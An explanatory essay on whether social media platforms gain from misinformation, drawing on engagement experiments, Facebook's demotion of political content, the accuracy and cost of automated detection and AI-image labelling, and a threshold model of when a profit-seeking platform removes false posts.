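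Hirshleifer and colleagues also found some evidence that misinformation holds attention. In the ordinary version, people spent more time on Baang after hearing a false post than after a comparable one that wasn't false. This is the experiment's closest measure of what a platform gains from falsehood, but it rests on those 30 or so posts. The experiment shows more clearly that careful checking can drive people away by slowing the service down, even if false posts don't appeal to them. A commercial platform would count those lost users as part of the cost of detection.

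### Evidence that misinformation drives people away

Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing that people might be more likely to click on misinformation in the short term, but that it was "not good for our business". *Social Media and Misinformation*, an article from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, quotes him and argues that a laboratory game supports him. In the game, from Mukherjee, Pascarella and colleagues' *Social Media, (Mis)information, and Voting Decisions* (2024), players had partisan interests in the outcome of a vote and could buy information before voting. Some groups could not share what they bought, others could share it only truthfully on a small social network, and a third set could also post falsehoods there.

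When falsehoods were allowed, players connected to fewer people and posted less. Their groups also voted worse than groups with no network, while groups with a truthful network voted better. The article concludes from this that, on the whole, platforms have an incentive to remove misinformation.

That goes well beyond what the game can support. Players had money at stake in their decisions, so an unreliable post was of little use to them, and they weren't there to be entertained. A patient comparing treatments for her tumour may well abandon a source that misleads her, as players did, but someone passing the time on a bus has much less reason to. The experiment does show that people will withdraw from a network they can't trust if they need accurate information from it, so a platform that relies on such users risks losing them.

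### When Facebook demoted politics

At least once, Facebook accepted that people would use it less. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it set out to show people less politics. It announced that it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, but according to a later internal document, it ignored them altogether. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation that Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* quotes at length.

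People used Facebook less when it demoted political content more harshly, according to Techdirt, which gives no figure. Views of established news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users considered less trustworthy, and complaints about misinformation rose. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs* reports that engagement with outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, and that Zuckerberg ended the harsher demotion by the end of June 2022 because of its costs. A spokeswoman said that Facebook had tested various approaches and adopted ones that reduced politics "while giving people the experiences they want".

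Facebook did continue to show less political content. According to the investigation, as quoted by Social Media Today, political content had fallen from 6% of views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, and Facebook now based its recommendations of sensitive posts more on what users said they valued and less on what made them react.

This episode is poor evidence that platforms profit from misinformation. Facebook demoted a whole subject, including accurate reporting that people wanted to read, and many of them were presumably annoyed at losing that reporting. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and that they disliked its divisiveness and misinformation. If so, software that could pick out the false posts might have cost Facebook less than demoting everything. Facebook kept the policy for months, which is also evidence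 that it doesn't always put engagement first. But its motive seems to have been weariness with accusations of political bias, which is also a business concern.

### Engagement now and users later

A company can also lose if holding people's attention today makes them less likely to return next year. Google apparently reached this conclusion about its own advertisements. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, Google researchers disclosed in 2015 that the company had halved the number of advertisements mobile users saw. They expected users to respond well enough to raise long-term revenue. Advertisements are not misinformation, but the example shows that a large company can measure such delayed effects and give up short-term revenue because of them.

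Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a model of how this might work with posts. They assume that a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, there is a probability q that she still has something to gain from another one. There is also a probability p that the post appeals to her impulses, in which case she goes on to the next whether or not she has anything left to gain. The average number of posts she views in a visit is then:

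posts per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term is the number of posts worth her time, and the second is the number of later posts she views before she manages to stop. Suppose q is 0.9, so that ten posts are worthwhile on average. Suppose also that each of these is worth 0.2 more to her than whatever else she could be doing, and that each later post leaves her worse off by 1. If no post appeals to her impulses (p = 0), she views ten posts and gains 2. If p is 0.5, she views 11 and gains 1. If p is 0.6, she views 11.5 and gains 0.5. If p were 0.75, she would view 13 and end up worse off by 1, so the thoughtful side of her, which decides whether to open the app, would stop opening it.

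A company that tested each of these changes by measuring the length of visits would approve every one until the user quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". But visits also get longer if q rises because the posts have improved, which benefits the user, so the company can't tell from the length of visits which of the two is happening.

This is a theory, and nobody has shown that false posts mainly raise p. If they do, short experiments would exaggerate what a platform loses by removing those posts, because such experiments record the shorter visits but miss the users who would otherwise have quit. A platform might also be able to avoid the trade-off. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, propose giving users an incentive to share accurate posts, and report that in their own research this reduced misinformation while maintaining engagement.

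### Why more engagement need not mean better-off users

People may use Facebook less after toxic posts disappear even if they didn't like those posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this possibility in a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. They told participants that they were recruiting someone to copy out the text of 100 social media posts, and had each participant practise on two. For some, the second practice post said that the writer hated Black people. For others, the same sentence ended in "Mondays". The researchers also compared a post containing an obscene insult with one containing a mild insult.

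Participants could click to read the comments, but earned nothing for doing so. Those who saw the racist post were 9.4 percentage points more likely to click than those who saw the post about Mondays. The average click rate was about 35%. The obscene insult increased clicks by less, and that increase could have been due to chance.

The researchers then asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 similar posts. The lowest bidder would get the job and receive the second-lowest bid, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. People asked for $0.62 more to copy racist posts, on an average of $13.61, and rated the practice posts as less entertaining. This suggests that the extra clicks did not mean people enjoyed the racist post. The obscene insult made no difference to the payment they asked for, and they found it slightly more entertaining than the mild version.

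So people may click on something they would rather not have seen. The price difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only participants who had passed every comprehension check. Even without that difference, nothing in the results suggests that people preferred the post they clicked on.

But hiding such posts doesn't necessarily make users happier. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. Users shown fewer toxic posts also reported feeling lonelier, perhaps because many of the hidden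 posts came from friends or their own political side and told them what others were arguing about.

In earlier experiments, people who gave up Facebook for several weeks had small improvements in well-being, so using the platform more doesn't reliably make people better or worse off. Readers also may not know that misinformation has harmed them. The woman who delayed her surgery might have rated the tea video highly and asked for very little payment to watch another, so her clicks and stated preferences wouldn't have shown the harm.

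### How large the trade-off looks

The best estimate is that reducing toxic posts on Facebook, using a strict threshold, cuts desktop time by about a tenth and desktop impressions by about a quarter over six weeks. This doesn't account for any change in advertising prices. The loss on Twitter was much smaller. The "bad for the world" tests suggest that a gentler policy can bring the loss close to zero, but it leaves more of the harmful content up.

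Removing misinformation would probably cause a smaller loss than hiding toxic content did, because there is less of it to remove. The extension in the toxicity experiment hid 4.9% of what participants would have seen on Facebook, whereas untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of the median American's feed there in 2020. However, the quarter of users who received most of that material might react more strongly. If most people value being able to trust what they read, removing falsehoods could even increase their use, which hiding toxic content did not do.

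No outside study appears to have measured how removing only false posts affects a large commercial platform's advertising revenue, or the number of people still using it a year or two later. Meta is in a much better position to know. It limited how much revenue its staff could give up to enforcement against scam advertisements, which suggests that it estimates such losses, at least for advertisements. It also stopped demoting misinformation in the United States in early 2025, as Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported. The company could estimate what it had been losing to the demotions by comparing use before and after that change, or by keeping the demotions for a small random group of users.

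## How well automated detection works and what it costs

A platform has to find false posts before it can remove or demote them. The cheapest methods detect only falsehoods that someone has already identified, while more capable methods cost more and are harder to test. Because most posts are not false, even a small error rate will cause a large platform to flag many of them by mistake.

### Looking up claims that fact-checkers have judged

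The same false claims recur, so a platform can catch some of them by comparing new posts with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already judged. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) describes how software converts the post and every claim in the database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the claims whose numbers are most similar to the post's. A language model then discards the irrelevant claims, leaving a short list of earlier fact-checks that a person or another model can use to reach a verdict.

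A system can match a post to an existing fact-check even if the two are worded differently or written in different languages. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) tested retrieval in 20 languages. In one example, the system classified a post as false because several fact-checks had debunked the claim that vaccination against the 1918 flu killed 50 million people.

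However, a database can't help with a claim that nobody has checked, and a test of matching may not show how a system handles one. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition for research teams, supplied 205,751 claims from 142 fact-checking organisations and asked teams to find the one that matched each social media post. The posts in its main dataset date from before 2023, and each has at least one matching claim. A high score therefore shows that a system can find an existing match, but not that it can detect when there is none, which is the usual situation on a real platform. An inaccurate system might match an oncologist's warning about the herbal tea to the old claim that the tea cures cancer, and flag the oncologist's post as misinformation.

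### Learning from labelled posts and from accounts

Engineers train a classifier on thousands of posts that people have labelled true or false, and it learns which words, images and other features go with each label. It then estimates the probability that a new post is false. This is cheap enough to do for every post on a platform.

However, the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of false posts rather than their falsehood. If most of the false posts in its training examples were excited videos about miracle cures, it may give a high score to an excited video about a real cure and a low score to a calm video recommending a false one. It also goes out of date, because examples collected before an epidemic contain none of the rumours about it. Engineers then need newly labelled examples just when false claims are spreading fastest.

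Other software analyzes the account behind a post rather than the post's claims. It estimates the probability that the account is fake or belongs to a coordinated campaign, based on signals that might include the account's age, how often it posts, and whether a hundred accounts shared the same link within a minute. Meta (2026), in a report on its work under the European disinformation code, says it acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fake accounts still made up 4% to 5% of Facebook's daily users.

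These numbers are a poor measure of misinformation, because a fake account may post nothing false and a real person can share a falsehood in good faith. Account signals are more useful when a few prolific accounts produce most of the material. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, found in 2025 that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted over 80% of the AI imagery in the TikTok search results it studied. A platform could identify many such accounts without judging each video.

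### Language models that search for evidence

A language model with web search can assess claims that aren't in any database. It writes search queries, reads some of the results and returns a verdict, usually with its sources.

Without search, a model has little information about anything that has changed since its training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) assembled 225 facts whose values changed after 16 February 2026, some of them from American drug labels. When GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered open questions about such facts from memory, it gave the current value in 24 of 103 answers (23%). Search doesn't remove the problem, because models sometimes fail to use the evidence they retrieve. The study also measured how often models that ran a search opened none of the pages they found. If a rumour is only an hour old, there may not yet be a reliable page about it.

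A good score can also mean that the model found somebody else's verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tries to prevent this in a Japanese-language test. Language models answered questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Fact-checking systems then judge individual claims from those answers, such as one about whether calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The systems may use evidence only from a list of accountable sources, which excludes two fact-checking sites. This is closer to judging a new claim, but language models wrote the claims, and people who post falsehoods on purpose may write harder ones.

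All these tests concern claims with a definite answer, which many misleading posts don't contain. A woman might say truthfully that she drank the tea for a month and her tumour shrank, but leave out that she was also having chemotherapy. A search would find nothing to contradict her. Whether the video is misleading depends on what viewers conclude from it, and two careful fact-checkers could disagree. They may also disagree about what would count as evidence for political claims, such as that migration is "out of control".

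Posts like these are common. Science Feedback's figure for X was 11% when it counted only misinformation, and 32% when it also counted abusive posts and borderline ones, which stop short of outright falsehood. Some of that increase is abuse, but a detector that judged every checkable claim correctly could still miss much of the rest.

### What platforms report about their own software

The platforms' own figures come closest to describing real feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, and to report how well their automated moderation performs. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the reports for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Precision is the share of flagged items that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items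 that the software flags.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96.3% | 99.96% |

The figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, from spam to nudity, so they don't show how well any platform detects misinformation. They also depend on each platform's rules. X can report a recall of nearly 99% and still carry plenty of health misinformation, because a false claim that no rule forbids doesn't count as a miss. A company can measure recall properly only by checking a random sample of the posts its software left alone. If it checks mainly posts that users reported, it will overlook the falsehoods that nobody recognised. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says AI will also help measure how common rule-breaking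 content is. That should cost less, but a model that can't detect a falsehood will also miss it when measuring.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure here, as YouTube's result for users' posts shows. YouTube's software reportedly flagged fewer than two in every thousand posts that broke the rules, yet its accuracy was 98.9%. These figures can both be correct if about 1.1% of the posts broke a rule. In that case, software that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

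Even with high precision, a platform can make many mistakes. Facebook reported that it took about 172 million actions on its own initiative in those six months for breaches of its terms. If its 96% precision applied to all of them, around 7 million were wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, again for all kinds of content.

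Performance in smaller languages is even harder to judge. Platforms are supposed to report performance for all 24 official EU languages, but of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language.

### A billion posts a day

Suppose a platform receives 1 billion posts a day and 1% of them are false. That makes 10 million false posts and 990 million legitimate ones. A detector with 95% recall flags 9.5 million of the false posts. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also wrongly flags 49.5 million of the legitimate posts. Only 9.5 million of the 59 million flagged posts are false, so the detector's precision is 16%.

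To add the cost of human review, assume that a moderator costs $12 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each post, which comes to 10 cents. Half a minute is enough to spot an obvious parody but not to look up the evidence on a cancer treatment. So assume also that a researcher on $30 an hour would need half an hour, or $15 a post. (All these prices are invented.)

| | 5% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
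|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |
| Legitimate posts flagged | 49.5 million | 0.99 million |
| Precision | 16% | 91% |
| Review at 10 cents a post | $5.9 million a day | $1.0 million a day |
| Review at $15 a post | $885 million a day | $157 million a day |

Researching every post the worse detector flagged would cost more than Meta earns from advertising on an average day. Even with the better detector, it would cost $57 billion a year. A platform of this size can therefore have people research only a small selection of the flagged posts, such as those spreading fastest.

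The platform usually can't move from the first column to the second by raising its threshold alone, because the table holds recall at 95% and a higher threshold would miss more false posts. If recall fell to 50%, precision would still be 83%, but half of the false posts would stay up undetected.

Precision depends as much on the share of posts that are false as on the detector. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 95% in a laboratory test where half the examples are false, but only 16% on the platform. A platform can narrow this gap by checking only topics where falsehoods are common. At a prevalence of 15%, roughly what Science Feedback found for Facebook on its five contested topics, precision would be 77%. However, the detector might well make more mistakes on those topics than on holiday photographs.

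Small tests also can't show that a detector's error rate is low enough for a large platform. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) gave models the same fixed evidence on 300 claims and compared a single judge model with a "tribunal" of models in several roles. By its own calculations, none of its comparisons could reliably detect a difference of three percentage points. On this imaginary platform, a false positive rate three points higher would mean 30 million more legitimate posts flagged every day. A detector that wrongly flagged none of 300 legitimate posts could still have a false positive rate of 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show that the rate was below 0.1%, it would have to flag none of about 3,000.

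### What a check costs

An automated check with web search costs a few cents. *ClaimCheck* (2025) puts the price of checking 100 claims at about $3 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and about $1 with its own system, which uses smaller models. At 3 cents each, checking a billion posts a day would cost $30 million a day, or about $11 billion a year. So it makes sense to run a cheap classifier first and use the expensive method only on the posts it flags.

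In the example, checking the 59 million flagged posts at 3 cents each would cost $1.8 million a day. If this second check kept 90% of the false posts and 5% of the legitimate ones, 11 million posts would remain, with a precision of 78%. Moderators could review these for another $1.1 million. The total of $2.9 million is about half the cost of sending every flagged post to moderators, although the second check would drop 10% of the false posts. In practice the saving might be smaller, because the second model may misclassify some of the same posts as the classifier, such as deadpan jokes.

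Longer texts cost more to check. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating false articles with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents, more than 100 times as much. Web search, at 2.5 cents a query, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, so a check would still have cost around 13 cents if the language model had been free. Cheaper models therefore reduce the cost of writing falsehoods by a larger percentage than the cost of checking them, unless search becomes cheaper too.

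Human judgement hasn't become cheaper in the same way, because a researcher still needs time to read the evidence, but platforms are using less human judgement. Companies rarely publish what they spend on detecting misinformation, so the number of moderators is the best public indication. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The platform removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 later in the year. If each moderator cost Meta $40,000 a year, another invented figure, the remaining 5,900 would cost $236 million a year. Meta earns that much from advertising worldwide in a little over eight hours.

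Meta plans to go further by switching from contractors to systems built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says these systems will replace more than 90% of reviewers for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the systems should catch more severe violations and scams, and that people will still write the policies and evaluate the software. The cuts show that Meta expects to need fewer people, but they aren't evidence that software has become as good as people at judging misinformation, partly because these moderators deal with every kind of rule-breaking and partly because Meta has stopped demoting misinformation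 in the United States.

### Marks that identify AI-generated media

Recognising that an image came from an AI tool can be much easier than deciding whether a claim is true. Many tools mark the images they produce, either with metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or with an invisible watermark in the picture itself. The best-known metadata standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. A platform's software reads the mark and labels the image. This fails if the tool adds no mark, editing or a screenshot removes it, or the platform doesn't look for it.

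AI-generated images and videos appeared in 24% of the misinformation that Science Feedback found on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 7% on Facebook. Of this AI-generated material, 16.5% carried a visible label, added by either the platform or the person who posted it. Science Feedback breaks that figure down as 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook, 0.9% on YouTube and nothing elsewhere. These are probably shares of all the AI-generated material, since they add up to roughly 16.5%, while rates within each platform would put the overall rate below 14%. If so, most of the labelled posts were on TikTok. One unlabelled YouTube video, with 61,700 views, showed an invented "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat, claiming that honey raises testosterone.

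Science Feedback didn't establish how many of these files had a mark the platform could have read. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this more directly by posting AI-generated images and videos itself. In its first audit, in October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test posts on their platforms, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

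Some of the failures began with the image generators. Meta's didn't seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It did add a mark in a format from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the audit that came from OpenAI's models, so they can label reliably when an image carries a mark they read. Andy Parsons, an Adobe executive who helps to lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read its data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing users a label. In those cases, the platform has already paid for the detection that a label would need.

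Since August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required AI companies to offer the public a way to check whether content came from their tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 providers that month. Seven appeared to have no such detector, and only one of the other six had one that recognised all of its company's images. More Californian requirements, including some for large platforms, will take effect in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

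Platforms have recently begun to do more. X was testing automatic labels in November 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). On 2 December, Facebook and Instagram said they would stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts if their software detected them and the creator hadn't labelled them. Instagram conceded that its systems "may not always get this right", and creators can ask for a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). If creators add the label themselves, the post becomes eligible for recommendation again (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). A video of an invented doctor could therefore return to people's feeds with a label and the same false claim about honey, unless another rule prevented it.

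## When a profit-seeking platform will use detection

Some platforms detect AI-generated images but never show users a label, so a company that has detection software won't necessarily act on the results. A company that cares only about profit will remove a post if it expects to lose less by removing it than by leaving it up. A short formula expresses this comparison and shows why a company's caution is weak evidence of its motives.

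### The costs behind a threshold

Five quantities matter for each item that the software scores:

- p is the probability that the item is false.
- r is the revenue the platform gives up by removing it.
- c is the cost of acting, such as the staff time needed to handle an appeal.
- e is the cost to the platform of removing an item that turns out to be legitimate.
- L is the platform's own loss from leaving a false item up, for instance because users stop trusting the site or advertisers withdraw.

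The platform pays r and c whenever it removes something. It pays e only if the item was legitimate, and avoids L only if the item was false. On average, then, removal is worthwhile when

p × L > r + c + (1 − p) × e

and solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = (r + c + e) ÷ (L + e)

Suppose that for the herbal tea video r is 4 cents, c is 1, e is 15 and L is 6 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If the software gives the video a 90% chance of being false, the company leaves it up, because on average removing it would save 5.4 cents and cost 6.5.

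Suppose that the video, if false, also does 79 cents' worth of harm to patients and hospitals. Counting this harm raises L to 85 and lowers the threshold to 20 ÷ 100 = 20%. The company therefore leaves up every video that scores between 20% and 95%, even though removing them would do more good than harm overall. But wrongful removals also harm outsiders. If losing the oncologist's warning about the tea costs her and her patients 80 cents, e rises from 15 to 95 and the threshold goes back up to 56%.

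A high threshold alone doesn't prove that a company is protecting its revenue. If r and c are both 0, e is 19 and L is 1, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. This company earns nothing from the video, and its threshold is high only because it wants to avoid mistakes. The 95% certainty Meta reportedly required before banning an advertiser for fraud therefore doesn't prove a revenue motive either. A threshold that changes with the revenue at stake would be better evidence. For example, the threshold of the company that earns 4 cents from the video would fall to 76% if it earned nothing. An outsider with access to the data could check whether a company demands more certainty before acting against bigger advertisers, but it might also do so because wrongly banning a big advertiser is a more expensive mistake.

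If L is no larger than r + c, the threshold is at least 100% and the company never acts, however good its detector. In the first example, L exceeds r + c by only one cent, so the company gains one cent when it correctly removes a false video, while everyone together gains 80 cents.

The company will also buy less detection if it ignores the harm to outsiders. On the imaginary platform with a billion posts a day, 16% of the posts flagged by the less accurate detector were false, and checking a flagged post again with web search cost about 3 cents. Even if the second check never made a mistake, it would be worth only 0.16 cents per flagged post to the company, so the company would skip it. With the harm to outsiders included, the check would be worth about 13 cents.

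### Reasons for restraint other than revenue

Part of e comes from users whose posts the platform wrongly removes. Shortly before the Fourth of July in 2018, Facebook's hate speech software removed a post quoting the Declaration of Independence because of a passage containing the phrase "merciless Indian savages". *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) uses this case to show how detection can go wrong. Software that looks for misinformation can embarrass a company in the same way, and users whose accurate posts it removes may stop posting.

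People also disagree about what a platform should remove. Liu and colleagues cite a Morning Consult survey in which 69% of adults wanted social media sites to remove misleading health information, but only 32% wanted fad diets such as detoxes removed. The tea video could fall into either category.

Executives may also believe that people should be free to say things others find objectionable. According to sources quoted in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's policy chief, called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". This belief may be sincere, but it also favours leaving up posts that earn money, so outsiders can't easily tell whether executives are acting on principle or for profit.

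Facebook executives weighed the risk of treating users unfairly when they considered a proposal called "Sparing Sharing". Because Facebook's ranking counted every reaction, someone who reacted to 1,500 posts influenced it far more than someone who reacted to 15. In 2017, the team cleaning up the news feed proposed limiting the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought this would help against spam and coordinated manipulation. People familiar with the debate told Horwitz and Seetharaman that Kaplan raised the case of a Girl Scout troop whose members share a lot of posts to sell cookies. Kaplan said he didn't remember the example, but that he had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weight by 80%.

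The Girl Scouts would have been false positives. How much weight they deserved depends on how many of the hyperactive accounts belonged to people like them. Some of those accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day.

Facebook also feared accusations of political bias. Its researchers had found a larger network of far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even an apolitical measure like demoting clickbait headlines reduced conservatives' reach more. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the news feed team, said such proposals had the opposite effect in other countries. A detector can therefore affect one party more than another without being less accurate about that party, but the party's politicians may not accept this.

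### The dispute over "correct the record"

In 2020, Facebook employees wanted to expand "correct the record", a tool that alerted people who had engaged with a false story and pointed them to an outside fact-check. Facebook was already using it for people who had shared COVID-19 misinformation. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed the expansion. The executives reportedly feared that the notifications would go disproportionately to people who had shared false news from right-wing websites.

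Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account. He said the tool had been less effective than Facebook hoped and that the company had decided to concentrate on other ways of curbing misinformation. He denied that Facebook had shelved the tool because of political concerns or because it reduced use of the site.

Neither version depends on lost advertising revenue, because a notification removes no posts. A fact-checker would already have judged the claim before Facebook sent a notification, so p would be close to 1 and few corrections would be mistaken. That means e hardly matters. The executives reportedly feared that people would punish the company for correct notifications. This backlash belongs in c because the company would face it whether or not the notification was right. If c is large enough, a more accurate detector won't change the decision. Rosen instead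 said that the tool did too little to reduce L. Facebook's own tests could show whether he was right about the tool's effectiveness, although both explanations could be true.

Roose and colleagues describe a similar dispute about software that detected "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments but don't break the hate speech rules themselves. Facebook used it only on groups, not on publishers' pages. Again, two people said that the policy team was worried about right-wing publishers. Rosen replied that the software could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that an opponent could reduce a page's reach by flooding it with abuse. Opponents can also exploit misinformation detection that relies heavily on users' reports, by reporting accurate posts as false.

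### Pressure from the US government in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against federal censorship. Techdirt, which is highly critical of his administration, argues that officials have since done what the order forbids. For example, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, got Meta and Apple to remove a Facebook group and an app that people used to report the activities of immigration officers. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports that a court found her demands violated the First Amendment. *VICTORY*, a statement from the free speech organisation FIRE, says the government agreed to end the pressure permanently. In June 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the JAWBONE Act, a bill to prevent officials from suppressing speech in this way. Techdirt notes that the Constitution already allows officials to persuade a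 platform but not to coerce it.

Bondi's demands made it riskier to leave something up, and the case was about the limits of official power, not falsehood. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has pushed in the other direction. In August 2026, MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) reported that the agency was considering suing YouTube for removing users' videos. In *Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, Сизов (2026) adds that the inquiry was in its final stage. The agency was examining whether YouTube had broken its own terms by banning or demoting content, and so misled people who signed up expecting to be able to post it. Nobody had formally accused YouTube of wrongdoing, and the inquiry could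 end without a lawsuit. YouTube declined to comment.

Such an inquiry raises e, because a wrongly suspended user could now help bring a federal case against the company. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, says companies must follow whatever rules they publish. A platform could comply by moderating more accurately, but it may be cheaper to delete the rule against misinformation. The commission may also have reduced L. In April 2026, the FTC (2026) and several states took action against the largest advertising agencies over alleged collusion, which could make advertisers less willing to avoid a platform together.

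Meta stopped demoting misinformation in the United States in early 2025. It could have wanted to recover lost engagement, avoid mistakes, act on a belief in free expression or please the new administration. Each motive raises the threshold, so the decision alone can't show which mattered most.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Liu and colleagues ask whether a platform would want a better detector if improving it cost nothing. In their model, users vary from 0 to 1 in how extreme their posts are. More extreme users gain more from posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cutoff and removes anything above it. It earns either a fixed amount of advertising revenue per user or a subscription fee that it sets.

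A platform that cares only about profit may still want to remove posts. In one example, Liu and colleagues set the maximum value of reading at 0.25 and the value of posting at 0.2 times the user's extremeness. Their formulas imply that without moderation only the most extreme 47% of people join, because the posts put everyone else off. If an advertising-funded platform with a perfect detector excludes the most extreme 29%, everyone else joins and its user base rises to 71%. A platform that charges a subscription would exclude the most extreme 59% to make the service worth paying for. Excluding 39% would maximise the total benefit to users, so the advertising-funded platform is too lenient and the subscription platform too strict.

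An imperfect detector misses some extreme posts and removes some moderate ones by mistake. A subscription-funded platform always gains from greater accuracy, because it can attract more users and charge them more. An advertising-funded platform may prefer a detector that makes some mistakes, even if fixing them is free. Some extreme users stay because they know many of their posts will get through, and if they outnumber the moderate users who leave, the platform has more people to show advertisements to. This happens only if users don't much mind having a post removed. Otherwise, mistakes drive away too many moderate users, and even an advertising-funded platform wants a perfect detector.

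The result depends on each user bringing in the same advertising revenue, however long they stay. Meta earns money from impressions, so it would lose revenue if extreme posts made moderate users spend less time on the site, even if nobody closed an account. The model also deals with extreme posts, which readers recognise and dislike. Someone who believes the tea video has no complaint about it, so a platform has less to gain from removing falsehoods than the model suggests. Liu and colleagues compared the written policies of 103 platforms and found that advertising-funded ones tended to be less restrictive. This is consistent with the model, but they don't regard it as conclusive, and a platform with a strict policy may still have a poor detector.

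Earning more from each advertisement can even improve what a platform recommends. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models an advertising-funded platform that shows people some content they don't value, because the exposure encourages its creators to make better content. As revenue per impression rises, users' attention becomes too valuable to use this way, so the platform relies more on paying creators and shows users less content they don't value. The model assumes that creators work harder when more people watch them, and it doesn't distinguish true content from false.

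### Losing users to a rival

Those two models have only one platform, and so does *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), which studies how advertising affects a platform's incentive to invest in quality. A real company also has to consider that its users might leave for a rival. *Social Media and Misleading Information in a Democracy* (Dave, Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2020) assumes that a platform that filters misinformation loses engagement and that its rivals gain some. Each platform then holds back from filtering unless somebody pays or taxes it, but that conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Hiding toxic posts sent some users to other social media, though nobody has shown the same for false posts on a large platform.

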